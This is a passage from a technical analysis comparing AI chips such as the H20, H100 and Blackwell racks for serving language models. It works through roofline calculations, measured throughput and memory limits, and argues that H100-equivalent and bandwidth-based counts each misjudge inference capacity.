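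The early estimate of "over 20%" is close to the 19% for small batches and may simply reflect the bandwidth ratio. For a dense model, the estimate stops being true above a batch size that a busy service can easily exceed.

### Why mixture-of-experts models move the tie

Most of the large open models now in use, like Kimi K2.6, are mixtures of experts, and for them the H20 and H100 tie at a much larger batch size. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Once a batch is large enough to need nearly all the experts, every threshold is therefore about 18 times (671/37) as high as in a dense model. Liu estimates that arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at about 670 users instead of 37. By the same reasoning, the tie with the H100 moves from 44 users to about 800, and arithmetic starts to limit the H100 only at about 5,300.

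These thresholds assume that each step touches every expert. If the model picks $k$ of its $E$ experts evenly at random for each token, the expected share that a batch touches is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^B$$

DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so 64 users already activate 87% of them. A single user activates only 3%, which makes each step much shorter on both chips but leaves the ratio between them at 1.19.

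The batch is all the users who share one copy of the weights. A model of this size needs many chips, so 800 users on a group of 16 H20s is only 50 per chip. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable (2025)*, a technical report from the Chinese AI company StepFun, applies the same logic to the expert layers alone. Those layers use 9 of every 256 blocks, including the shared one, so the report's formula gives a threshold of about 1,050 users for the H20.

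### Two attention designs

The thresholds so far leave out the KV cache. How much arithmetic a chip does per byte of cache depends on how many attention heads use that byte.

In grouped-query attention (GQA), a small group of heads shares one set of keys and values. For each stored token, a head multiplies its query by the key and then adds the value, suitably weighted, to its output. That takes two operations per number in the key and two per number in the value. If $m$ heads share the same keys and values, and each number takes up $b$ bytes, the intensity is

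$$I_{\text{GQA}} = \frac{2m}{b}$$

In Alibaba's open model Qwen3 MoE 235B, 16 query heads share each set of keys and values, so the arithmetic intensity of attention is 32 operations per byte at 8 bits. That is below the ridge points of both the H20 and the H100.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, which all the heads use. The software could expand this list into separate keys and values for every head, but in decode it usually rearranges the calculation so that each head works on the compressed list directly. This keeps the cache small and makes every byte do a lot of work. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads and stores 512 compressed numbers and 64 for position. A head uses all 576 for the score and 512 for the output, so at one byte per number

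$$I_{\text{MLA}} = \frac{128 \times 2 \times (576 + 512)}{576} \approx 484$$

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* gives 512 because it counts the values at the same length as the keys. Both numbers are slightly below the H100's ridge point of 591 and more than six times the H20's 74. Attention is therefore bandwidth-bound on the H100 and strongly compute-bound on the H20, and a larger batch doesn't change this.

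The StepFun report also counts the bytes and operations per output token at 8,192 tokens of context, with everything in 8 bits. Dividing these counts by each chip's specifications gives the following times for attention, summed over all layers.

| Attention, per output token | Qwen3 MoE 235B (GQA) | DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Cache read | 789 MB | 288 MB |
| Operations | 25 billion | 147 billion |
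| H20: memory time | 0.197 ms | 0.072 ms |
| H20: arithmetic time | 0.085 ms | 0.497 ms |
| H100: memory time | 0.236 ms | 0.086 ms |
| H100: arithmetic time | 0.013 ms | 0.074 ms |
| H20 speed relative to the H100 | 1.19 | 0.17 |

The longer of the two times determines each chip's speed. For Qwen3, the memory time is longer on both chips, so the H20 is faster. For DeepSeek-V3, the memory time is longer on the H100 but the arithmetic time is longer on the H20, which lowers the H20-to-H100 speed ratio almost to the H20's H100e rating.

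The next table gives the H20's speed as a fraction of the H100's for a full decode step, which includes the rest of the model as well as attention. The calculation assumes that the chips read all the weights once per step and can't overlap attention with the other layers.

| Users sharing the weights | Dense model, no cache | Qwen3 MoE 235B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.0 |
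| 256 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 768 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Very many | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

For DeepSeek-V3, attention removes most of the advantage that the experts gave the H20. The number of users at which the two chips tie falls from about 800 to about 80, or to about 310 if the chips can fully overlap memory reads with arithmetic. For Qwen3, the chips tie at about 680 users without overlap, and with full overlap the H20 never falls behind. Longer contexts widen the difference between the models. At 32,768 tokens and very many users, the ratio for Qwen3 rises from 0.76 to 1.04, while the ratio for DeepSeek-V3 stays at 0.17.

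Some servers run out of memory before they reach the lower rows. Liu calculates that if each of 16 H20s keeps a full copy of DeepSeek's cache, they run out at about 70 users with 8,192 tokens each, before arithmetic becomes the limit. Dividing the users among the chips raises the maximum to about 640.

StepFun's engineers estimated the cost of output tokens at assumed cloud prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. They assumed that both chips ran at their theoretical limits, with batches large enough to make the cost of reading weights negligible. A million output tokens from Qwen3 MoE at 8,192 tokens of context then cost $0.075 on H20s and $0.143 on H800s. For DeepSeek-V3, H20s were more expensive, at $0.164 compared with $0.068 on H800s. At these prices an H20 costs 2.7 times as much per H100e as an H800, so an operator who buys by the H100e would predict neither result.

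### Measurements of attention alone

Meng and Pan (2026) report the cleanest test of this arithmetic in *GQLA*. They designed an attention layer that can run as either MLA or GQA with the same weights, and timed both forms on an H800 and an H20-3e, with 128 users, 8,192 tokens of context and 16-bit numbers. To simulate splitting the heads over eight chips, they also gave one chip an eighth of the heads. The last column gives the roofline prediction from the chips' specifications.

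| Form | H800, tokens/s per layer | H20-3e, tokens/s per layer | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA, all heads on one chip | 261,300 | 47,400 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GQA, all heads on one chip | 74,700 | 100,600 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| MLA, an eighth of the heads | 312,700 | 95,400 | 0.31 | 1.43 |
| GQA, an eighth of the heads | 558,200 | 742,000 | 1.33 | 1.43 |

Three of the four predictions are good. With all heads on one chip, MLA is faster on the H800 and GQA is faster on the H20-3e. Even if each chip runs its faster form, the H20-3e reaches only 0.39 of the H800's speed, because MLA's cache is much smaller than GQA's.

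With an eighth of the heads, MLA reaches only 19% of its predicted speed on the H20-3e, compared with 88% on the H800. A likely reason is that Hopper chips multiply matrices in blocks of 64 rows, which Zhang and colleagues describe as wasting arithmetic when there are fewer rows to fill. An eighth of 128 heads is 16, so three-quarters of each block would be empty. This would slow the H20-3e more because, unlike the H800, it has no arithmetic capacity to spare.

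The same waste could explain a StepFun result that otherwise contradicts the derivation. StepFun timed one attention layer, including the ordinary matrix multiplications before and after attention, on four chips with 256 users.

| Attention layer, 8,192 tokens | H800 | H20 | H20 relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MoE (GQA) | 382 µs | 812 µs | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 372 µs | 1,252 µs | 0.30 |
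| Step-3 | 281 µs | 438 µs | 0.64 |

The GQA layer took three times as long on the H20 as reading its cache should have. Each chip had about 1.07 gigabytes of cache to read, which takes 0.27 milliseconds at full bandwidth. If the software filled only 16 of every 64 rows, the arithmetic would take at least 0.46 milliseconds, making the H20 compute-bound. StepFun used FlashAttention-3, a widely used library. Meng and Pan ran GQA with Tencent's HPC-Ops library and came within about 12% of the H20-3e's bandwidth limit. The H20's advantage in GQA therefore seems real, but it depends on software that uses the chip's limited arithmetic capacity efficiently.

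StepFun's own model, Step-3, has an intensity of 128 operations per byte at 8 bits. The engineers chose this value so that the model would run well on several kinds of chip. The roofline predicts a ratio of 0.69 for its attention, close to the measured 0.64.

Complete servers show a smaller effect, because attention is only part of the work. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 to their design and ran it on eight H20-3e chips with prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. At the same batch size, the GQA form produced 22–35% more output tokens per second than the MLA form. With 8,000-token prompts and 64 users, for example, output rose from 330 to 405 tokens per second. The conversion left average scores on eight standard tests almost unchanged, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

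### Serving DeepSeek on H20s: decode

Zhang and colleagues report Ant Group's results from serving DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. They ran decode on groups of 16 H20s, with prompts of 4,096 tokens, answers of 1,536 tokens and speculative decoding. They offered three service levels with different limits on the time per output token.

| Limit per output token | Users per chip | Output tokens/s per chip |
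|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 |

Going from 32 to 48 users per chip, a 50% increase, raises output by only 6%, so the chips are close to a limit. Results with speculative decoding suggest that the limit is arithmetic. Guessing more tokens at a time raised output by about 21% with one user per chip, from 43 to 52 tokens per second, but lowered it by about 18% with 32 users per chip, because the chips no longer had idle arithmetic units to check the extra guesses.

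Nobody seems to have published the same test on H100s, but two other deployments of the same architecture offer fairly close comparisons. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's average on H800s as 1,850 output tokens per second per chip, with contexts averaging about 5,000 tokens. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, the research group behind the serving software SGLang, reports about 2,790 output tokens per second per H100 with 2,000-token prompts (22,300 per eight-chip server).

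Ant Group's best H20 result is 0.39 of the H800 figure and 0.26 of the H100 figure. DeepSeek's average applies to a service that gives each user at least 20 tokens per second, which corresponds to Ant Group's 50-millisecond level, where the ratio is 0.36. The H20 reaches 0.29 of the 2,324 peak that DeepSeek recorded in profiling.

These ratios are well above the H100e rating and far below the bandwidth ratio, as the calculation for MLA with large but finite batches would suggest. StepFun's operation counts imply that the H20s used about 35% of their peak 8-bit arithmetic in decode, compared with about 15% for the H800s and H100s.

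The comparison probably favors the H20, because Ant Group published its results in September 2025, several months after the other two, and ran attention in 8 bits, while DeepSeek's official version uses 16. Software greatly affects the chip's throughput. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), Ant Group engineers describe serving a newer DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on the 141-gigabyte H20. With 32 users per chip and 4,000-token prompts, successive software improvements raised output from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip on the same hardware. A smaller group of 16 chips reached 760 per chip.

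The same engineers also measured speed with a single user. Eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second, compared with a reported 384 on B300s, a much newer Nvidia chip. In the number formats used, a B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed and 1.67 times its bandwidth, yet the B300s were only 1.42 times as fast. The B300 figure comes from a separate source, so small differences in settings may affect the ratio, but they can't explain the gap between 1.42 and 46.

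### Serving DeepSeek on H20s: prefill

In theory, the H20 has no advantage in prefill. Liu calculates that an 8,192-token prompt for a DeepSeek-V3-type model requires 606 trillion operations, not counting attention. At half their peak speed, sixteen H20s would take at least 256 milliseconds and sixteen H100s about 38.

Half of peak speed is a good assumption for the H20. With 4,096-token prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured 16,500 input tokens per second on a server of eight H20s, or about 2,060 per chip. At two operations per token for each of the 37 billion active weights, that is 52% of the chip's peak.

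The faster chips did much worse relative to their peaks.

| Prefill of DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | Input tokens/s per chip | Share of peak 8-bit speed | H20 relative to this chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | 2,060 | 52% | 1 |
| H800, DeepSeek | 4,026 | 15% | 0.51 |
| H100, LMSYS | 6,540 | 24% | 0.32 |

DeepSeek's figure excludes tokens whose cache was already stored. The H20's 0.32 and 0.51 are two to three times its H100e rating of 0.15, although the rating should fit prefill better than any other stage. The difference comes entirely from utilisation, and communication between chips probably explains part of it. DeepSeek spread its prefill over 32 chips in four servers, which have to exchange data at every expert layer, whereas Ant Group kept each prompt within one server. DeepSeek's figure is also an average from a live service, while Ant Group's comes from a benchmark. A well-tuned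 H100 server running the same prompts might therefore bring the ratio much closer to 0.15.

Slow prefill still affects how Ant Group uses its H20s. It runs two eight-chip prefill servers for each group of 16 decode chips, so that queues don't delay the first token past its time limit. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it uses the 96-gigabyte H20s for prefill and saves the 141-gigabyte version for decode. With the model spread over four of those prefill servers, a million-token prompt takes 43.7 seconds.

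## Memory size, links between chips and number formats

The comparisons of decode speed on the H20 and H100 used the same number of users for both chips, which isn't always possible. A chip has to hold the model's weights and every user's cache at once, so it can run out of memory while its arithmetic units are still mostly idle.

### How many users fit

If a chip has $M$ bytes of memory, the weights take up $W$ and each user's cache takes up $C$, the largest possible batch is

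$$B_{\max} = \frac{M - W}{C}$$

rounded down. In 8-bit format, the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 70 gigabytes, and a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 1.34 gigabytes. The table gives the largest batch and the theoretical decode speed for a single chip, and then for eight chips that share one copy of the weights. The calculation ignores traffic between the chips and assumes that attention can't overlap with the other layers.

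| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per chip | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| One chip: memory left for caches | 10 GB | 26 GB | 71 GB |
| One chip: users | 7 | 19 | 52 |
| One chip: output tokens/s | 295 | 796 | 1,786 |
| One chip: relative to the H100 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Eight chips: users | 424 | 520 | 788 |
| Eight chips: output tokens/s per chip | 2,120 | 1,240 | 2,850 |
| Eight chips: relative to the H100 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.35 |

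A single H20 is worth 2.7 H100s for this job, compared with 1.19 if measured by bandwidth alone. An H200 is worth six. All three chips take between 24 and 29 milliseconds per decode step, but the H100 produces only seven tokens per step. The real gap is probably larger, because serving software needs some memory for its own working data. If it needs 5 gigabytes, the H100 has room for three users and the H200 for 49.

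Eight chips working together store one copy of the weights instead of eight. Each H100 then has 71 gigabytes for caches instead of 10, and its output rises about sevenfold. The H200's lead over the H100 shrinks to 1.35 times, and the H20 falls behind the H100 because its arithmetic units are too slow for 520 users. Memory size therefore matters most when a model only just fits.

Two racks of 72 chips can have the same H100e rating but different serving capacity. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia racks whose chips have the same memory bandwidth, links and 8-bit speed, so each chip in either rack counts as 2.5 H100e. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, compared with the GB200's 192, and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out, the GB300's largest lead was at an interactivity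 of 27 tokens per second, where it processed 2.83 times as many tokens per second per chip. At maximum output, it processed only 1.24 times as many.

SemiAnalysis attributes the larger gap to memory, and its list of runs supports this. The model's 4-bit weights take about 800 gigabytes, which fits on four GB300s but not in the 768 gigabytes of four GB200s. Some of the GB300 runs used only four chips for prefill, while every GB200 run used at least eight. The comparison doesn't isolate memory, because the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic must also have helped. The figure of 2.83 is also an interpolation between a handful of measured setups.

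### Splitting a model across chips

Chips that share a model have to exchange data at almost every layer. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the two main ways to divide the weights. Tensor parallelism cuts every weight matrix into pieces, one per chip. Each chip multiplies its piece for every token, and the chips then add up their partial results, up to twice per layer. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

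Tensor parallelism gives every chip an equal share of the work, which makes it better for small batches. When expert parallelism is used with few users, some experts receive several tokens and others none, so some chips sit idle. In large batches the load evens out, and expert parallelism needs less communication.

Spreading the experts over more chips also reduces how much each chip reads from memory. If 32 chips share one copy of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights, each reads about 21 billion per step in a large batch. If each group of eight chips holds its own copy, each chip reads 84 billion. In 4-bit format, at a GB200's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, those reads take 1.3 milliseconds with one shared copy and 5.2 with four.

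The saving only helps if the links between chips are fast enough, because DeepSeek-R1 needs around 120 exchanges between chips per decode step. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to any of the other 71. An ordinary B200 server links only eight chips at that speed. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, traffic between such servers ran at 50 gigabytes per second per chip.

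That comparison nearly isolates the effect of the links, because the two systems use nearly the same Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis ran both in May 2026 with 4-bit weights, 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, speculative decoding, the same serving software, and separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. The throughput figures count both input and output tokens.

| Interactivity, tokens/s per user | B200, tokens/s per chip | GB200 NVL72, tokens/s per chip | Ratio |
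|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12,292 | 14,125 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 6,968 | 9,379 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3,047 | 6,781 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 941 | 4,130 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 583 | 1,922 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 332 | 432 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 193 | 186 | 0.97 |

The rack's links matter between low and very high interactivity, where the rack can spread the experts over 32 chips and do most of the communication during computation. In SemiAnalysis' B200 runs, the experts never extended beyond eight chips. At low interactivity, batches are so large that each weight read serves many users with or without the rack's links. At very high interactivity, so few tokens are in flight that even the slow network has spare capacity.

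The peak ratio of 4.39 is less certain than the rest, because SemiAnalysis had no GB200 run near 125 tokens per second per user. It interpolated between a run at 91, which processed 7,698 tokens per second per chip, and one at 164, which processed 1,149. The rack's lead was about 1.7 times at 91 and 2.3 times at 164. Other results support a large lead in the middle of the range. With 8-bit weights and 8,000-token prompts, SemiAnalysis lists the rack as 2.4 times as productive per chip at 76 tokens per second per user, and 1.09 times at 164.

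The rack's advantage also peaks at different speeds in different tests. Patel and colleagues found in February 2026 that the rack led by a factor of almost 3 at 60 tokens per second per user and had nearly no advantage at 130. In the May results, its lead was only a factor of 1.2 at 60 and was close to its maximum at 130. Differences in software and workload probably explain the change, but the change means that no fixed correction factor can work for chips in a rack.

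### Four-bit weights and four-bit arithmetic

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 saves memory and doubles a chip's effective bandwidth. A GB200 chip reads 8 terabytes per second, which is 8 trillion weights at 8 bits each or 16 trillion at 4 bits. Chips with 4-bit arithmetic units also calculate faster.

| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second, trillions | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
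| Dense 4-bit operations per second, trillions | none | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best speed with 4-bit weights, relative to the H100 | 1 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

The H100 can store 4-bit weights but must convert them to a longer format before multiplying, so the last row compares its 8-bit speed with the others' 4-bit speed. An H100-equivalent based on 8-bit speed rates the two Blackwell chips the same, although one is twice as fast at 4-bit as at 8-bit and the other is three times as fast.

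Even among chips without 4-bit arithmetic, the gain from 4-bit weights varies. In the Llama 3 70B example on a single chip, the weights shrink to 35 gigabytes. The H100 then has room for 33 users instead of seven, and its theoretical output rises from 295 to about 1,390 tokens per second. The H200 was much less constrained by memory, so its output rises only by half, from 1,786 to about 2,680. These figures assume that the cache stays in 8-bit format. With very long conversations, the cache makes up most of the memory traffic, so shrinking the weights helps less.

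Measured gains don't always match the specifications. For GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the fastest conventional results for one user as 256 tokens per second in 4-bit format and 136 in 8-bit, close to the expected factor of two. But the GB300 should, on paper, outperform the GB200 by a factor of 1.5 in 4-bit work and match it in 8-bit work, whereas Patel and colleagues measured leads of up to 1.1 times in 4-bit and up to 1.5 times in 8-bit. They suspect that immature software limited the 4-bit gain. The GB300's extra memory may explain the 8-bit gain, since an 8-bit model leaves less room for caches.

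Software can also cancel the benefit of 4-bit formats. AMD's MI355X competed well with the B200 in 8-bit tests with separate prefill and decode, but fell far behind when Patel and colleagues switched to 4-bit weights. The 4-bit format also lowers quality slightly. DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly lower with it on a set of school mathematics problems, but these are too easy for current models to show much of a difference.

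Links, memory and number formats together can raise a chip's serving performance far above its H100e count. Patel and colleagues measured up to 100 times the performance of an H100 on the GB300 rack with 4-bit weights, and up to 65 times with 8-bit weights, although each GB300 counts as only 2.5 H100e. The hundredfold gap occurs at 116 tokens per second per user, a speed at which H100s can only serve very small batches. At 40 tokens per second per user, Blackwell's advantage in tokens per dollar was a factor of 9.7.

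### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras design chips without HBM. The chips hold weights in static random-access memory (SRAM), on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up so much space that a chip can hold very little of it. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) gives the specifications of the Groq 3, which Nvidia sells under a licensing deal. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer and sells it in a system called the CS-3.

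| | H100 | Groq 3 chip | Groq 3 rack, 256 chips | Cerebras CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 0.5 GB | 128 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 150 | 40,000 | 21,000 |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bandwidth relative to the H100 | 1 | 45 | about 12,000 | about 6,300 |

A Groq 3 chip performs 1,230 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.62 H100e. It has no HBM, so it counts as zero by HBM bandwidth, but by total memory bandwidth it counts as 45 H100s. The last figure is misleading because the chip's ridge point is only about 8 operations per byte. When it serves a dense 8-bit model to more than about four users at once, arithmetic becomes the limit and the chip can't use all its bandwidth.

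Capacity is the more serious constraint. A 70-gigabyte model needs at least 137 Groq 3 chips. A full rack of 256 then has 58 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 43 users with 8,192 tokens each if the rack stores the caches itself. A single H200 has room for 52 such users. One Llama 3 70B conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 21 gigabytes in 8-bit format, a sixth of the Groq rack's memory or nearly half of a CS-3's. Kimi K2.6, at roughly 500 gigabytes, would need 12 CS-3s just to hold its weights.

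In return, each user gets very fast answers. NVIDIA reports 3,400 output tokens per second from its Groq 3 system on Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 100,000 tokens of context. That is 294 microseconds per token, while a Groq rack can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds. Doubling the SRAM bandwidth would therefore hardly change the speed, because nearly all the time must go to something other than reading on-chip memory, presumably passing results between chips and other fixed delays.

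Fixed delays also limit ordinary GPUs when they serve one user. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s have enough bandwidth to generate about 3,000 tokens per second with GLM-5 in 4-bit format, more than ten times the fastest conventional result. Normal serving software runs a model as thousands of short programs, each taking time to start and finish. TileRT, a newer engine, runs all of decode as one continuous program and reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s with 8-bit weights, but it could serve only one request at a time when SemiAnalysis tested it in August 2026. Part of the speed of on-chip designs therefore comes from avoiding software delays, which GPUs can also partly avoid.

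### Giving prefill and decode to different chips

Chip companies have begun to design hardware for a single stage of inference. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX for prefill, which needs relatively little bandwidth. The chip had the arithmetic units of Nvidia's Rubin generation and 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards. The H100e would count such a chip at its full arithmetic speed, even though the chip would be poor at decode.

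The CPX has not yet reached the market. Nvidia left it off the roadmap at its March 2026 conference, apparently replacing it with the Groq 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, told reporters that the company had postponed the idea to a later generation rather than cancelled it, according to Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* (2026). In September, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the project and planned to begin production in the first quarter of 2027.

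The CPX that Kuo describes differs a good deal from the original. According to 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new CPX has 168 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of HBM, and almost the same arithmetic speed as a standard Rubin GPU. It saves money by using less memory and slower links, and Nvidia would recommend one CPX for each Rubin GPU. Nvidia doesn't appear to have confirmed any of this.

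Hardware for decode is further along. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the Groq 3 rack, designed to work alongside Rubin GPUs that handle prefill, was in full production. On 1 December, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a design in which GB300 racks process the prompt and CS-3s generate the answer. The companies expect to offer it through Cerebras' cloud service before the end of the year, and say that deployments in customers' own data centres have begun.

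A mixed fleet can serve more requests than its chips could separately. Suppose an operator has equal numbers of H100s and H20s and serves Llama 3 70B in 8-bit format, with 8,192 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. The decode times below come from the eight-chip groups in the first table, and the prefill times assume both chips reach their peak arithmetic speed.

| Per request | H100 | H20 |
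|---|---|---|
| Prefill, seconds of one chip's time | 0.62 | 4.17 |
| Decode, seconds of one chip's time | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Requests per second if each chip does both | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Working separately, an H100 and an H20 complete a total of 1.11 requests per second. If the H20 only decodes, it can finish 1.24 answers per second. The H100 can then do all the prefill and the remaining decoding, and together they complete 1.45 requests per second, or 30% more. The pair counts as 1.15 H100e in both cases. A unit that assigns each type of chip a fixed value and adds up those values can't reflect the difference, because an H20 is worth more to an operator who also has H100s.

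The 30% figure applies to chips that run the two stages in turn. If each chip could overlap them perfectly through chunked prefill, arithmetic would limit both types of chip in this example, and splitting the stages would bring no gain. In practice, overlap is far from perfect. Patel and colleagues found that on Nvidia hardware, using separate groups of chips for the two stages beat combined serving at almost every level of interactivity, even when both groups used the same chip.

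Splitting also adds traffic, since the prefill chip has to send each finished cache to the decode chip. At 50 gigabytes per second, the cache in this example takes 27 milliseconds to move, and the cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes 0.4 seconds.

The size of the gain from the new mixed systems is still unclear. Nvidia claims that a Groq rack paired with a Rubin rack delivers 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a Blackwell rack on trillion-weight models, but this figure includes the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that neither company has published a speed for the GB300 and CS-3 pairing.

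Buyers of specialised chips also fix their ratio of prefill to decode chips at purchase, whereas operators with GPUs can move them between the two tasks within hours, as SemiAnalysis notes. The right ratio is hard to predict. Kuo estimates that reading input and building caches makes up more than half of all inference work. In SemiAnalysis' recordings of real coding agents, however, the median request has 140,000 input tokens, and servers could in theory reuse a median of 99.2% of the input from earlier turns. A request with both median values would need prefill for only about 1,100 tokens. With such requests, an operator who had bought one prefill chip for every decode chip would have little use for most of the prefill chips.

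## Adding up memory bandwidth instead of operations

Much of the H20's value that the H100e leaves out comes from the chip's fast memory, so the simplest alternative is to count bytes per second of memory bandwidth instead of operations per second. An analyst multiplies the number of each chip shipped by its bandwidth and adds up the results, which requires almost the same data as the H100e.

### Epoch AI's bandwidth series

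Epoch AI tracks the total memory bandwidth of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined bandwidth of the chips shipped between 2022 and the end of 2025 at about 70 million terabytes per second, growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. Epoch AI describes this total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports its H100 and H200 sales together. The mix doesn't affect a count in H100e, but it does affect total bandwidth, because an H200 reads its memory 43% faster than an H100. Epoch AI therefore models the H200's share of shipments as an S-shaped (logistic) curve with three unknowns: when the share reached about half, how long it took to rise from 20% to 80%, and where it levelled off. A simulation draws many values for these unknowns and gives more weight to those that fit six public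 estimates. Four are quarterly shares, which rise from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 25%, 55% and then 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The other two are totals of about 2 million H200s produced and about 4 million chips of both types sold outside China by October 2025.

Some of this evidence is weak. For the third quarter of 2024, the market research firm TrendForce said only that the H200's share remained limited, which Epoch AI turned into 25%. The figure of 2 million H200s is inferred from a press report that exports to China could reach a million and a US rule that caps those exports at half of cumulative US sales. But an error in the split between H100s and H200s would change the world total by at most about 8%. The 4 million chips would have a combined memory bandwidth of 13.4 million terabytes per second if all were H100s, and 19.2 million if all were H200s.

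Epoch AI also gives a 90% range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, and of 4.0 to 4.5 for annual growth. These ranges come from varying the assumptions about which version of each chip buyers bought, so they don't cover all the uncertainty about how many chips there are. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the number of Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed by the end of 2025 at 2 to 3 million, mainly by extrapolating from two data centres that it estimates hold about half of them. At about 2.9 terabytes per second per chip, that difference of 1 million chips alone amounts to almost 3 million terabytes per second.

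The growth rates are poor evidence that the world's chips have become richer in bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that total bandwidth has grown 4.1 times a year, and that total H100e has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If both rates described the same chips over the same three years, bandwidth per H100e would have risen by a factor of $(4.1/3.3)^3 \approx 1.9$. It was at most 4.7 terabytes per second at the end of 2025 (70 million divided by more than 15 million H100e), so it would have been at most about 2.4 at the end of 2022. That can't be right, because Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip of 2022, has more than 6 terabytes per second per H100e, and the H100 has 3.35. Epoch AI probably fitted the two rates over different periods, which matters a lot for a running total that starts near zero.

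### Bandwidth-equivalents

A bandwidth total becomes easier to compare with the H100e if it also uses the H100 as its reference chip:

$$\text{bandwidth-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{\beta_i}{\beta_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $\beta$ is memory bandwidth, as in the roofline formula. The world's 70 million terabytes per second come to about 21 million bandwidth-equivalents.

| Chip | H100e | Bandwidth-equivalents | Bandwidth-equivalents per H100e |
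|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

For most of these chips it makes little difference which unit an analyst picks. The H20 is the outlier.

Counting chips by memory bandwidth works well for small-batch decode. By this measure, a B300 equals 1.67 of the 141-gigabyte H20s that Ant Group tested, fairly close to its reported lead of 1.42 times for a single user.

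In prefill, or in decode with very large batches, it fails. It rates an H20 at 1.19 H100s for work in which the chip can do only 0.15 of an H100's arithmetic, so it overrates the H20 by a factor of eight. The H100e underrates the H20 by the same factor in small-batch decode. The two errors are always the same size, because both equal the ratio of the two chips' ridge points:

$$\frac{\beta_i / \beta_{\text{H100}}}{P_i / P_{\text{H100}}} = \frac{P_{\text{H100}} / \beta_{\text{H100}}}{P_i / \beta_i} = \frac{591}{74} \approx 8$$

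In the roofline model, the bandwidth count and the H100e are equally wrong at the geometric mean of the two chips' ridge points, here 209 operations per byte. A server running a dense 8-bit model with negligible caches reaches that point at about 105 users. An H20 is then worth 0.42 of an H100, and each unit is off by a factor of 2.8. The bandwidth count is more accurate with fewer users than that, and the H100e with more.

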